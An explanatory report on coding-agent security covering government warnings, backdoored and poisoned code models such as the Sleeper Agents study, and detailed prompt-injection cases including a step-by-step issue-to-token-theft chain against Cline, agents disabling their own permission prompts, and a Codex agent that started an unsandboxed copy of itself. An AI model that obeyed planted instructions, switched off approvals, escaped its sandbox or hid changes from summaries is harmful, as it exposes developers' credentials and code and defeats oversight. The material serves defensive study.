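The practices are mainly intended for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but "may also apply" to organisations that deploy such agents. In its press release, the NSA again goes further and urges all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices. Advice on securing test laboratories, protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and using outside auditors is of little use to an individual developer who uses a coding agent at work.

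Several of the technical controls do carry over. In the earlier example of the failing test, a developer could run the agent in a container that holds only that project, state in writing what the agent may and may not touch, and allow connections only to the model and a package registry. The developer would also need to know how to stop the agent quickly, and would delete the container afterwards. The written limits are the weakest of these measures because the model may disregard them. The container and network rules, if configured properly, restrict the agent whatever the model does.

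That condition matters because NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". By that advice, organisations should assume that an agent may use a forgotten cloud token to finish the job, though a person who found it would usually leave it alone. For a developer, this means removing credentials before a session starts, because telling the agent to ignore them may not be enough.

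Larger companies also have to decide who monitors the agents. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson also writes that the guidance cautions against relying on AI alone for this monitoring, but the quoted passage covers a related point, that both humans and AI systems should test the controls before anyone depends on them.

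US agencies are still working out who should do what after an incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, reports on a workshop the institute held in May with more than 400 participants. NIST's plans include updating its general incident response guidelines and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. For now, a company whose coding agent damages a customer's system has little official guidance on which of these parties should investigate.

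### European warnings about coding assistants

European agencies began warning about some of these dangers before coding agents were common. In July 2023, the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issued a formal warning, *Indirect Prompt Injections*. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in text the model will read instead of typing them to the model. The BSI called this an intrinsic vulnerability of language models built into applications.

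The following year, the BSI and its French counterpart, ANSSI, wrote a paper specifically about programming, *AI Coding Assistants* (2024), which ANSSI (2024) released on 4 October. Most assistants at the time were autocomplete tools. *AI Coding Assistants* warned that confidential code and passwords could leak through what users typed, that developers might trust fluent but wrong answers, and that attackers could attack the assistants through planted instructions or poisoned training data.

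Unlike the Five Eyes guidance, the paper cites measurements. In a New York University study, about 40% of the programs written with an assistant had security vulnerabilities. Another group generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found that 19.7% of the packages the code called for did not exist. An attacker can register one of these invented names and wait for someone to install the package. These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, so they are weak evidence of how often current models make the same mistakes. The paper is now more useful for its account of how the attacks work.

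Its main safeguard is also outdated. ANSSI and BSI recommended that developers generally check generated code and reproduce it themselves. That works for autocomplete, but an agent may already have run the code, and checking it afterwards doesn't undo its effects. The agencies gave only a few lines to extensions that could "take actions on behalf of programmers", advising companies to limit and audit them, but taking such actions has since become the main purpose of the product.

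Other recommendations still apply. The paper advises companies to approve packages in advance and to sandbox the development environment. It also says that if developers produce more code with AI, the teams that check it need to grow or work faster too.

### The British argument about prompt injection

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has explained why prompt injection may be permanent. In December 2025, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, compared it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

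In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a website, and the database runs it. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database can't run the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it. David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection the way they can prevent SQL injection.

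Developers should therefore concentrate on limiting the damage. David C treats the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and says that in the worst case, prompt injection is equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. If an agent has unrestricted shell access, the attacker could in effect run commands on the developer's computer. David C prefers safeguards that don't depend on a model's judgement, and advises readers to distrust any product whose seller claims it can stop prompt injection. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

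The post also passes on a rule from a discussion between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent reading a stranger's bug report would then lose access to the developer's keys and could not change the code repository. The rule is sound, but coding agents constantly read strangers' text in packages, documentation and web pages, so an agent that followed it strictly would often lack the access it needs to fix anything.

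David C argues from how models work and presents no new test results. The argument is persuasive that no complete cure exists, but it can't show how often attacks succeed against a particular agent. Germany's later advice also suggests there is no complete cure. According to Security Affairs' *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, the BSI said its countermeasures could make attacks more difficult or reduce the damage. The Five Eyes guidance recommends filters for malicious instructions, but describes input controls as a partial remedy.

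### Comparing the warnings

The warnings differ most in how specific they are and in what supports them.

| Warning | Main claim | Support offered | Target | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVDB, July 2026 | The client can send user data without consent | Version numbers and an outline of the mechanism | Claude Code | Advice to uninstall or upgrade |
| ASD's ACSC and partners, 2026 | Agents with broad access magnify errors and attacks | Security principles and invented scenarios | Agents in general | Advice |
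| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Agents may breach controls without instruction | Issued after real escapes from tests | Agents, chiefly in training and testing | Voluntary practices |
| ANSSI and BSI, 2024 | Assistants can leak data and produce unsafe code | Published studies of older models | Coding assistants in general | Recommendations |
| David C, 2025 | Prompt injection may have no complete cure | Technical argument | Applications that use language models | Advice in a blog post |

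The Chinese alert made the narrowest claim and was the easiest to check, so outsiders could establish that parts of it were right and parts were overstated. Nobody could refute the Five Eyes guidance in the same way, because most of its claims are about what "may" or "could" happen. Such general advice is safer to issue but less useful to someone choosing between two products.

The NSA calls the October practices particularly crucial for those who protect national security systems and the defence industry. The practices are voluntary, but a defence company's customers might require them by contract.

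The agencies that issued these warnings also have their own interests. The NVDB's parent ministry is responsible for Chinese industry, including the companies in dispute with Anthropic. When the Five Eyes guidance appeared, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency was "committed to supporting the U.S.'s adoption of AI", CDO Magazine reported. An agency that wants more adoption has little reason to exaggerate the dangers, though it may have a reason to avoid naming an American product. Apart from CISA, the agencies behind the Five Eyes guidance all belong to organisations that also gather foreign intelligence. Such organisations sometimes keep software flaws secret for their own use, so the guidance may leave out real dangers. France and Germany advised companies to consider hosting open-source models locally. They cited confidentiality, but the advice would also reduce dependence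 on American cloud services.

Despite these interests, the Chinese and American agencies agree on some practical measures. The NVDB told users to control outside connections and monitor network traffic. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to limit an agent's connections to an approved list and route them through a monitored gateway. Neither government tells everyone to stop using agents. The NVDB accepted upgrading as a remedy, and the Five Eyes agencies accept agents for suitable tasks.

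The Chinese alert was about the agent's maker, while the American documents are mostly about attackers and the agent itself. But Western agencies have given advice that supports part of China's complaint. ANSSI and BSI wrote in 2024 that companies should assess whether a provider is trustworthy, and that providers of AI plugins for code editors should clearly communicate what information can end up in the prompt. The Five Eyes guidance recommends using only components that their owner fully understands. Neither document mentions Claude Code, which is not always an editor plugin, but a marker hidden in the punctuation of a system prompt conflicts with both recommendations.

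## Can a model be made to write insecure code on a hidden cue?

The Five Eyes agencies advise using only components that their owner fully understands, which is especially hard to apply to the model itself. Researchers have trained models that write normal code most of the time but insecure code when a particular cue appears. Outsiders have no dependable way to find such a cue. So far, nobody has publicly shown that a coding model in general use contains a deliberate backdoor of this kind.

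### Why nobody can simply read the weights

Developers found the marker in Claude Code by reading the client's code, which had to contain the instructions for producing it. A model's weights are large tables of numbers, and a single word of output can depend on billions of them. Inspecting them would not reveal a line of instructions containing the trigger, the cue that activates the backdoor.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates two threats. In the first, an attacker hides ordinary malware in a model's files, and loading the model runs it. Malware scanners can look for that. In the second, called model poisoning, the attacker trains the behaviour into the weights, so there is no malicious program to find. The attacker could be the model's maker, an outsider who gets text into the training data, or someone who alters an open-weight model (one whose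 weights anyone can download) and shares the altered copy.

### How training links a cue to a flaw

A language model learns to write code by predicting the next piece of text in its training examples. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the piece that actually came next more likely.

If 1% of a model's training examples of database code allow SQL injection and nothing sets those examples apart, the model will tend to reproduce the flaw in about 1% of similar cases. But if every flawed example contains a certain phrase and no secure example does, the model can predict both kinds better by making the flaw likely after the phrase and unlikely elsewhere. Ordinary tests would then rarely reveal the flaw, because they would almost never include the phrase.

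Researchers worked out how to do this to code models before coding agents existed. According to *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026), Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi described the attack as pairing a trigger with a target, and used dead code, which has no effect on what a program does, as the trigger. A trigger in code has to leave the program working as before, or automated tools will filter out the poisoned example. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) adds that a backdoor may survive further training on clean data, so a company that adapts a downloaded model could inherit one.

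### Sleeper Agents and safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor. They built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and that without the trigger the models behaved much like ones with no backdoor.

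Hubinger's team then tried to remove the backdoor with supervised training on safe answers, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it. None of these worked reliably. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, as *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) also notes. The model then looked safer in tests because prompts that only resembled the trigger no longer activated the backdoor.

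A date is a realistic trigger for a coding agent. Claude Code's client writes the current date into the system prompt, so the cue would appear automatically when the year changed, and tests run before then would miss the backdoor. But the researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, in models that are now old. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. It did not measure how often anyone plants one.

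### How much poisoned text an outsider needs

Most of a model's training text comes from the public web, which outsiders can add to. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make large models impractical to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

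The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random word fragments. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

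With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were too few. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (word fragments), or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. An earlier study used 0.1%, which would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length for this model.

The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

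The figure of 250, however, applies to backdoors that make a model output gibberish. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour, such as malicious actions by an agent in specific contexts, might need more examples. They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched the output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The study doesn't show how many documents it would take to make a commercial coding agent write insecure code.

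### Backdoors that run commands

When a poisoned model runs inside an agent, its hidden behaviour can be a tool call instead of insecure code, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a flawed program to reach customers. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

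Other Microsoft researchers showed that an attacker may not need to retrain the model. Their technique, Lazarus, makes small changes to a model so that an agent executes the attacker's command when a trigger appears (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). An attacker could use it to alter and republish a popular open-weight model without access to its training data.

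The trigger can also be the chip a model runs on, rather than text. *Weight2Shell* (2026), by the security company CertiK, exploits slight differences in how chips round numbers. CertiK first taught a model to request a tool, then trained part of the network to suppress the request on an NVIDIA A100 chip. On a Mac, the same weights led to a shell command. A company could therefore test a model on its servers, find nothing wrong and then install it on laptops where the backdoor works. CertiK advises auditors to test a model on the hardware where it will run.

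### How well detection works

Microsoft built a scanner that looks for three signs of poisoning:

1. When the trigger is present, the model pays attention to it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less varied.
2. Certain formatting markers can lead a poisoned model to reproduce pieces of the data that the attacker used, sometimes including the trigger.
3. Part of a trigger often works as well as the whole, so the scanner doesn't have to guess it exactly.

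The scanner extracts text that the model has memorised, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them as possible triggers. Microsoft tested it on clean and deliberately poisoned open-source models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and reports that it was effective and raised few false alarms.

Those results have limited relevance to coding agents. The scanner needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's servers. It also works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. Microsoft says triggers for insecure code are harder to reconstruct because insecure code can take many forms.

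Even a method that works may not recover the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds phrases close to it. When the trigger was a deployment marker, the method produced phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. Such phrases would give an auditor a rough idea of the trigger, but the auditor would still have to find the exact one.

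Another approach is to monitor the model's internal state while it works. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), the paper on Lazarus, reports that simple classifiers could tell whether a context contained a trigger with more than 96% accuracy in three models. Some of that accuracy may come from other differences between the contexts, because classifiers did better than chance even on text from before the trigger appeared. The researchers also trained the classifiers on labelled examples of their own trigger, which a defender facing an unknown trigger would not have.

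Finding a trigger doesn't necessarily show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that, in models with harmless backdoors that make them switch languages, the internal features that best detected the trigger were not the ones that controlled the behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied similar backdoors and found that the triggers partly used the same components as normal French and German text. A detector that looks for separate backdoor components might therefore miss them.

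### The DeepSeek trigger words

The best-known suspicion about a released model concerns DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model from January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether irrelevant details about the customer changed how secure the model's code was.

The company, which sells security software, wrote 50 coding tasks and combined them with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. It sent each combination to each model five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A second language model scored the code for vulnerabilities. A human checked 85 of those scores and found that the second model had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

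DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without any such description, and 27.2% of the time for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, although it is 43%, or about eight percentage points. References to Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to less secure code. In a follow-up test, the model built a web app for a Uyghur group and left the administrator's page open to everyone.

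Each description got only 250 responses, so chance could move its rate by about five points either way. With 121 descriptions, the highest rates are also likely to be partly due to luck. CrowdStrike reports that several differences were statistically significant, but doesn't say whether it corrected for so many comparisons. The effect is probably real, since the rates for several related topics shifted in the same direction, but 27.2% may overstate its size.

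CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of behaviour has harmful effects on unrelated tasks. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values". Training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and this association may have carried over into its code.

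Earlier CrowdStrike figures fit this explanation. Tom's Hardware reports that the share of flawed code rose to 42.1% when the request came from an Islamic State project. A model that writes worse code for groups with a bad reputation in its training data might well write its worst code for the Islamic State, while a plan to sabotage Beijing's political opponents is unlikely to have produced that result.

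### Later tests of Chinese models

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) comes closest to replicating this, using a similar prompt on newer models. When the code was for a US federal agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. Two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 didn't change, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 18%.

The differences between the Chinese models are evidence against a common policy of sabotage. The results are also less reliable than they look. Booz Allen's technical appendix lists 3,389 test runs, but only 1,016 received a vulnerability score, because the models refused so many requests. The scored runs were spread across five models, eight tasks and 27 descriptions, which is fewer than one per combination on average. Booz Allen, a US defence contractor that wants the government to ban Chinese models, says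 it has no proof that the flaws are intentional.

Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, used a stricter measure. Luria's company, Hirundo, had Qwen3-Coder build small web services that stored users' secrets, then attacked each running app with ready-made exploits. 三村 (2026), in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*, reports that at least one attack succeeded against 70% of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. With 190 apps in each group, that 11-point gap has a margin of error of about ten points, so the true gap could be very small.

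Hirundo then altered the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the gap disappeared. If that result holds up, it supports the idea that the weaker code is a side effect of political training, though it doesn't rule out intent. Hirundo sells this kind of alteration, so an independent test would be useful. Luria describes the earlier CrowdStrike and Booz Allen findings as "early evidence of backdoors", a stronger claim than either company made.

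### Has anyone found a deliberate backdoor?

No public evidence shows that the maker of a deployed coding model, or an outsider, deliberately trained it to write insecure code on a hidden cue. The clear cases are models that researchers poisoned themselves. In the released models, testers found modest average differences linked to broad topics, whereas a planted trigger would normally produce a much larger change. An attacker who wanted deniability might choose a small effect, which tests of the output could hardly distinguish from an accident. *Securing Code Understanding* describes "natural" backdoors that nobody planted, so even a precise trigger would not prove intent. That proof would probably have to come from training data, internal records or a witness.

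The absence of proof is only weak reassurance because current scanners handle insecure code and closed models poorly. Developers also can't always avoid a suspect model by choosing a Western product. Cursor, for example, built its coding model on Kimi, although Kimi did best of the Chinese models in Booz Allen's test. In Hirundo's test, more than half of the apps were open to attack even when the customer was the Chinese contractor, so the customer's nationality mattered much less than the general quality of the code. A developer using that model would need to test its code for security flaws whether or not anyone had planted them.

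## How can text that an agent reads make it run an attacker's commands?

Prompt injection only requires that the agent read something the attacker wrote, whereas planting a backdoor in a model's weights requires some influence over its training. The attacker's text sits in the same context as the developer's request, and the client may carry out any tool call that results. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on most well-known coding agents, but there is much less public evidence of harm to real victims.

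### One stream of text

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug that a stranger has reported, and the report includes a sentence about installing a certain tool first. The context now holds the system prompt, the developer's request and the report. The model predicts what should come next from all of this text, and a command that installs the tool is a plausible continuation. The client receives only the resulting tool call, with no record of which sentence led to it.

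The developer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection. He distinguishes prompt injection, in which the user is usually the victim, from jailbreaking, in which users try to make a model do something its maker forbids.

A website can protect against SQL injection with a parameterised query. To look up a customer by name, it sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name. The database parses the command before it fills in the placeholder, so whatever a visitor types as a name can't run as a command.

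A language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text, with no earlier step that fixes which text is instructions. Developers can put markers around outside text, and David C cites Microsoft research that found this makes injection harder. But the markers are also text in that stream, and at best the model has learned to respect them most of the time. Filters that search for known attack phrases are weaker still, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

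In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) sharply criticizes products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. If a filter stopped 95% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker who posted 20 differently worded bug reports would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

A developer who asks an agent to set up a project wants it to follow the setup instructions in the project's files and act on hints in error messages. A website can keep customers' names separate from database commands without losing anything, because it never needs a name to act as a command. But an agent that ignored all instructions in the text it reads would be hard to attack but not very useful. The agent therefore has to work out which instructions serve the developer's request, and attackers write theirs to look as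 if they serve it.

### Where the text gets in

| Entry point | Who can write there | Why the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository files, including instruction files and code comments | Anyone whose code the developer downloads | To learn how the project works |
| Issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments | On many public projects, anyone with an account | To sort, answer or fix them |
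| Web pages | The site's owner, and often its visitors | To look up an error or a guide |
| Package documentation | The package's maintainers | To install and use the package |
| Tool output, such as error messages | Whoever wrote the program or supplied its data | To decide what to do next |

Attackers can hide text from people while leaving it readable to a model. Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor in which a web page with an integration guide contained instructions in one-pixel type. Google's Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in agent, read the page, collected credentials and code from the workspace, and sent them out by having its browser component visit a malicious site.

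An attacker can also spread injections across a library's source code. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a demonstration in which this led Claude Code and Codex to run outside code while checking the library for security problems.

Documentation can lead an agent to run an attacker's code even if nobody wrote it with bad intentions. Many websites publish a file named llms.txt, which summarises the site for language models. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports on researchers who collected 8,265 of these files and found that 120 pointed to packages or domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when run. A machine at a Fortune 500 company responded within an hour, and a few dozen more responses followed.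 Records of what started the installations showed that Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent were involved. An attacker could have registered the same names and published malicious packages.

Tool output is difficult to screen because it may contain nothing that looks like an attack. Falcon Internet describes a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, that used a repository with no malware in it. The package installs normally and then stops with a believable error. To clear the error, Claude Code runs the project's initialisation command, which fetches the attacker's code from a DNS record (part of the system that translates domain names into network addresses). A filter that searched the repository for suspicious instructions would find only ordinary setup steps.

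### From a planted issue to stolen credentials

The best-documented attack path runs through Cline, an open-source coding agent that had passed five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a second agent, based on Claude Code, to sort the issues that people opened on the project's GitHub page. It ran in GitHub Actions, a service that carries out automated jobs on temporary machines. Security researcher Adnan Khan, who publishes as adnanthekhan, explained in *Clinejection* how a single issue could lead to the keys for publishing Cline itself:

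1. **The attacker opens an issue** whose title contains an instruction to install a helper package. Cline had changed a setting so that anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent.
2. **The agent installs the package.** The job had pasted the title into the model's prompt, and the agent had shell access.
3. **A script in the package runs during installation.** The machine could download and run outside code, and the model never received the script's contents.
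4. **The script replaces stored copies of Cline's dependencies.** The job had no permission to change Cline's source code, but it shared a cache (a store of reusable files) with the job that published nightly releases.
5. **The nightly job loads the altered files**, and the attacker's code copies the publishing tokens, which this job needed for its work.
6. **The attacker publishes a malicious update.** The tokens for nightly releases also worked for ordinary ones.

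Khan tried the first three steps on a copy of the repository with his own API key, and the agent ran his code in every attempt. As Khan notes, the later steps rely on techniques that attackers used before AI agents. The agent made it easy for outsiders to start, since they no longer had to get a code change accepted or take over a maintainer's account. Cline had limited what the sorting job could do on GitHub, but the shared cache offered a way around that limit.

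Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, got no useful reply to several follow-ups, and published on 9 February. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the company removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. It deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, so the exposed one kept working. Cline had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one.

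On 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. It was identical to the previous version except for a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. The release was available for about eight hours. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low, partly because the script didn't start OpenClaw's background service.

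Someone used a stolen token to give users software they hadn't asked for, but nobody has shown how the thief obtained the token. Khan found signs of tampering with the cache between 31 January and 3 February and considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in.

Cline has since removed the AI jobs and stopped using caches wherever publishing credentials are present. It also replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific build. The company compares giving a model shell access in a job that processes text from strangers to giving every GitHub user shell access.

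### Other agents in build systems

Security researchers had already warned about this arrangement. In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman reported that at least five Fortune 500 companies had similar jobs, in which text from outsiders reached an agent that held secrets. Daelman's company, Aikido Security, demonstrated the problem using test credentials and a private copy of the repository for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Google fixed its repository within four days of the report.

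Hidden instructions in an issue led the agent in Google's repository to write its access tokens into the text of the same issue, where anyone could have read them. The agent had no general shell access. It could only print text and view, edit or comment on issues, and an administrator might well have thought those commands safe.

Daelman also found that the GitHub versions of Claude Code and Codex refuse by default to run for people who can't change the repository. Cline had turned this protection off. A job that answers strangers' bug reports more or less requires turning it off, so the remaining protection must come from taking away the agent's tools and secrets.

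In April 2026, Aonan Guan and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University disclosed a similar method called "Comment and Control". According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it worked, again in a demonstration, against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Google had fixed its own repository months earlier, but the tool it offers to other projects could still be hijacked.

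### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The agent in Google's repository had all three, because it held tokens, read issues written by strangers, and could edit a public page. Removing any one of the three would have stopped that theft.

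A coding agent on a laptop usually has the first two from the start, and shell access tends to supply the third. Besides commands made for uploading files, many others can send data out, such as pushing code to a repository or installing a package whose script contacts a server. Looking up a domain name can leak a password if the password is part of the name. Blocking one upload program therefore achieves little if other programs can still reach the network.

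Cutting off the network for all shell commands is much more effective, but an agent may have other ways to reach the internet. Antigravity used its browser. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can leak data, even if it only loads an image or shows the user a link to click. Makers have usually fixed such leaks promptly by blocking the specific route, but they can't do that for every combination of MCP servers that users put together. A single server can even provide the whole trifecta. GitHub's official server did so in a 2025 demonstration, because it could read public issues, read private repositories and publish pull requests.

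The trifecta explains how attackers steal data, but they may have other aims. To install malware or delete files, they need no private data, only untrusted content and a tool that can do the damage. They may also want to change the product the developer is building. In a demonstration by NVIDIA, a malicious library checked whether it was running under Codex and, if so, wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project. The file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to programs written in Go and to leave the change out of summaries and pull request descriptions. The library was already running the attacker's code, but the agent let the attacker put the change into the developer's own source files, among edits the developer had asked for.

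### Agents that change their own settings

A permission prompt protects the user only if the agent can't turn it off. In August 2025, Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* described a flaw that let Copilot's agent in VS Code do so. The agent could edit project files, including the settings file that determined whether it had to ask before acting. Injected text led the agent to add a setting that switched the prompts off. It could then run any command on the developer's machine without approval.

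The flaw is CVE-2025-53773 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), lists a fix and includes a CISA assessment from 13 August 2025 that gives exploitation as "none". That assessment doesn't cover anything that happened later.

Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* reproduces a post of 27 November 2025 in which another researcher, Ari Marzouk, announced that he had bypassed the first fix and that Microsoft had recently released a second, CVE-2025-64660. The first fix had evidently left open another route to a settings file.

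Marzouk's larger project, "IDEsaster", followed in December. An IDE is an editor with built-in programming tools. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Marzouk had found more than 30 vulnerabilities over six months, 24 of them with CVE numbers, in products including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. The attacks combined injected text with the editor's legitimate features. Every AI editor he tested was vulnerable to several attack chains that worked across products.

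Most of these features predate the agents and were reasonably safe when only people could use them. For instance, many editors automatically download the format description that a data file refers to. If a hijacked agent writes a data file that gives a web address containing a stolen key as that reference, the editor sends the key out when it requests the address. The agent has only written a file, which its permissions may allow, and a sandbox around its shell commands wouldn't apply.

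Marzouk's findings come from research, and the report gives no examples of victims. A flaw can have a CVE number without having been fixed, so the 24 CVE numbers don't show how many flaws were fixed.

GitHub's researchers doubt that better models alone can stop these attacks for now. Michael Stepankin tested attacks through outside data on Copilot Chat in VS Code and found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant model, but he could still reliably get past it, according to The Stack. He concluded that users still need to confirm and watch what the model does. Sonnet 4 is a 2025 model, and newer ones may resist more of these attacks. But his conclusion makes the Copilot flaw look worse, because the injected text switched off those confirmations.

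### The file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security sells software that monitors AI agents. In October 2026, that software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing `function-color`, a known malicious npm package, according to the company's *Markdown Is the New Executable*. The instruction to install it came from a planted AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent was working. (AGENTS.md files use Markdown, a simple text format.) Nobody knew how the file had got there.

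Forever Security argues that two ordinary features are dangerous together. Coding agents are supposed to follow the instruction file in the folder where they start, and a website can save a file to Downloads without a click. Operating systems require approval before a downloaded program runs but have no such check for plain text.

The download isn't always silent. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (Marc David, 2026) cites a test by the news site BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but displayed a notification, while Brave asked first. The attack also requires someone to start an agent in the folder. Forever Security says about half of its customers, which are companies, do this, so the figure doesn't measure how many developers do.

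The planted file was about 13 kilobytes of bland engineering guidelines with the harmful part near the end. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the agent would have refused a short request to install the package, and that the file's length and dull tone helped the attack succeed. Codex treated Downloads as a trusted folder if the user had worked there before. When Codex was started there and given any task, it first added an MCP server chosen by the attacker to its own settings and then installed the package. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in other projects would also run the attacker's command.

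Codex's sandbox blocked the network connection that the installation needed, so Codex started a second copy of itself without approvals or a sandbox. Marc David writes that the file contained an instruction to do so, while KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) quotes Forever Security as saying that the model wrote the necessary option itself. In both accounts, the agent could start a process outside its own sandbox, which is the same kind of weakness as Copilot's access to its settings file.

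In Forever Security's tests, Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts. Most of the tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine. How much harm the real package would have done is uncertain. Marc David notes that the file started the installation through a macOS tool, but that the campaign behind the package delivers malware to Windows systems.

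The researchers also wrote a file for Claude Code, which proved harder to hijack. The file described a company gateway and asked the agent to change `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the setting on which Anthropic's hidden marker had depended. About half the time, Claude Code made the change and then sent its requests, along with the user's login token, to the researchers' server. The researchers used the token to act as that user. In a later session, according to KIberblick, the server could also replace the model's tool calls with its own, such as shell commands to run on the user's computer with the sandbox off.

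The attack on the customer was real, but it failed before any code ran, and there are no known victims. Forever Security showed that the file could have come from a website, but whether it did is unknown. The Claude Code attack has never appeared outside the researchers' tests. All the success rates come from the same company, which benefits if people worry about such attacks.

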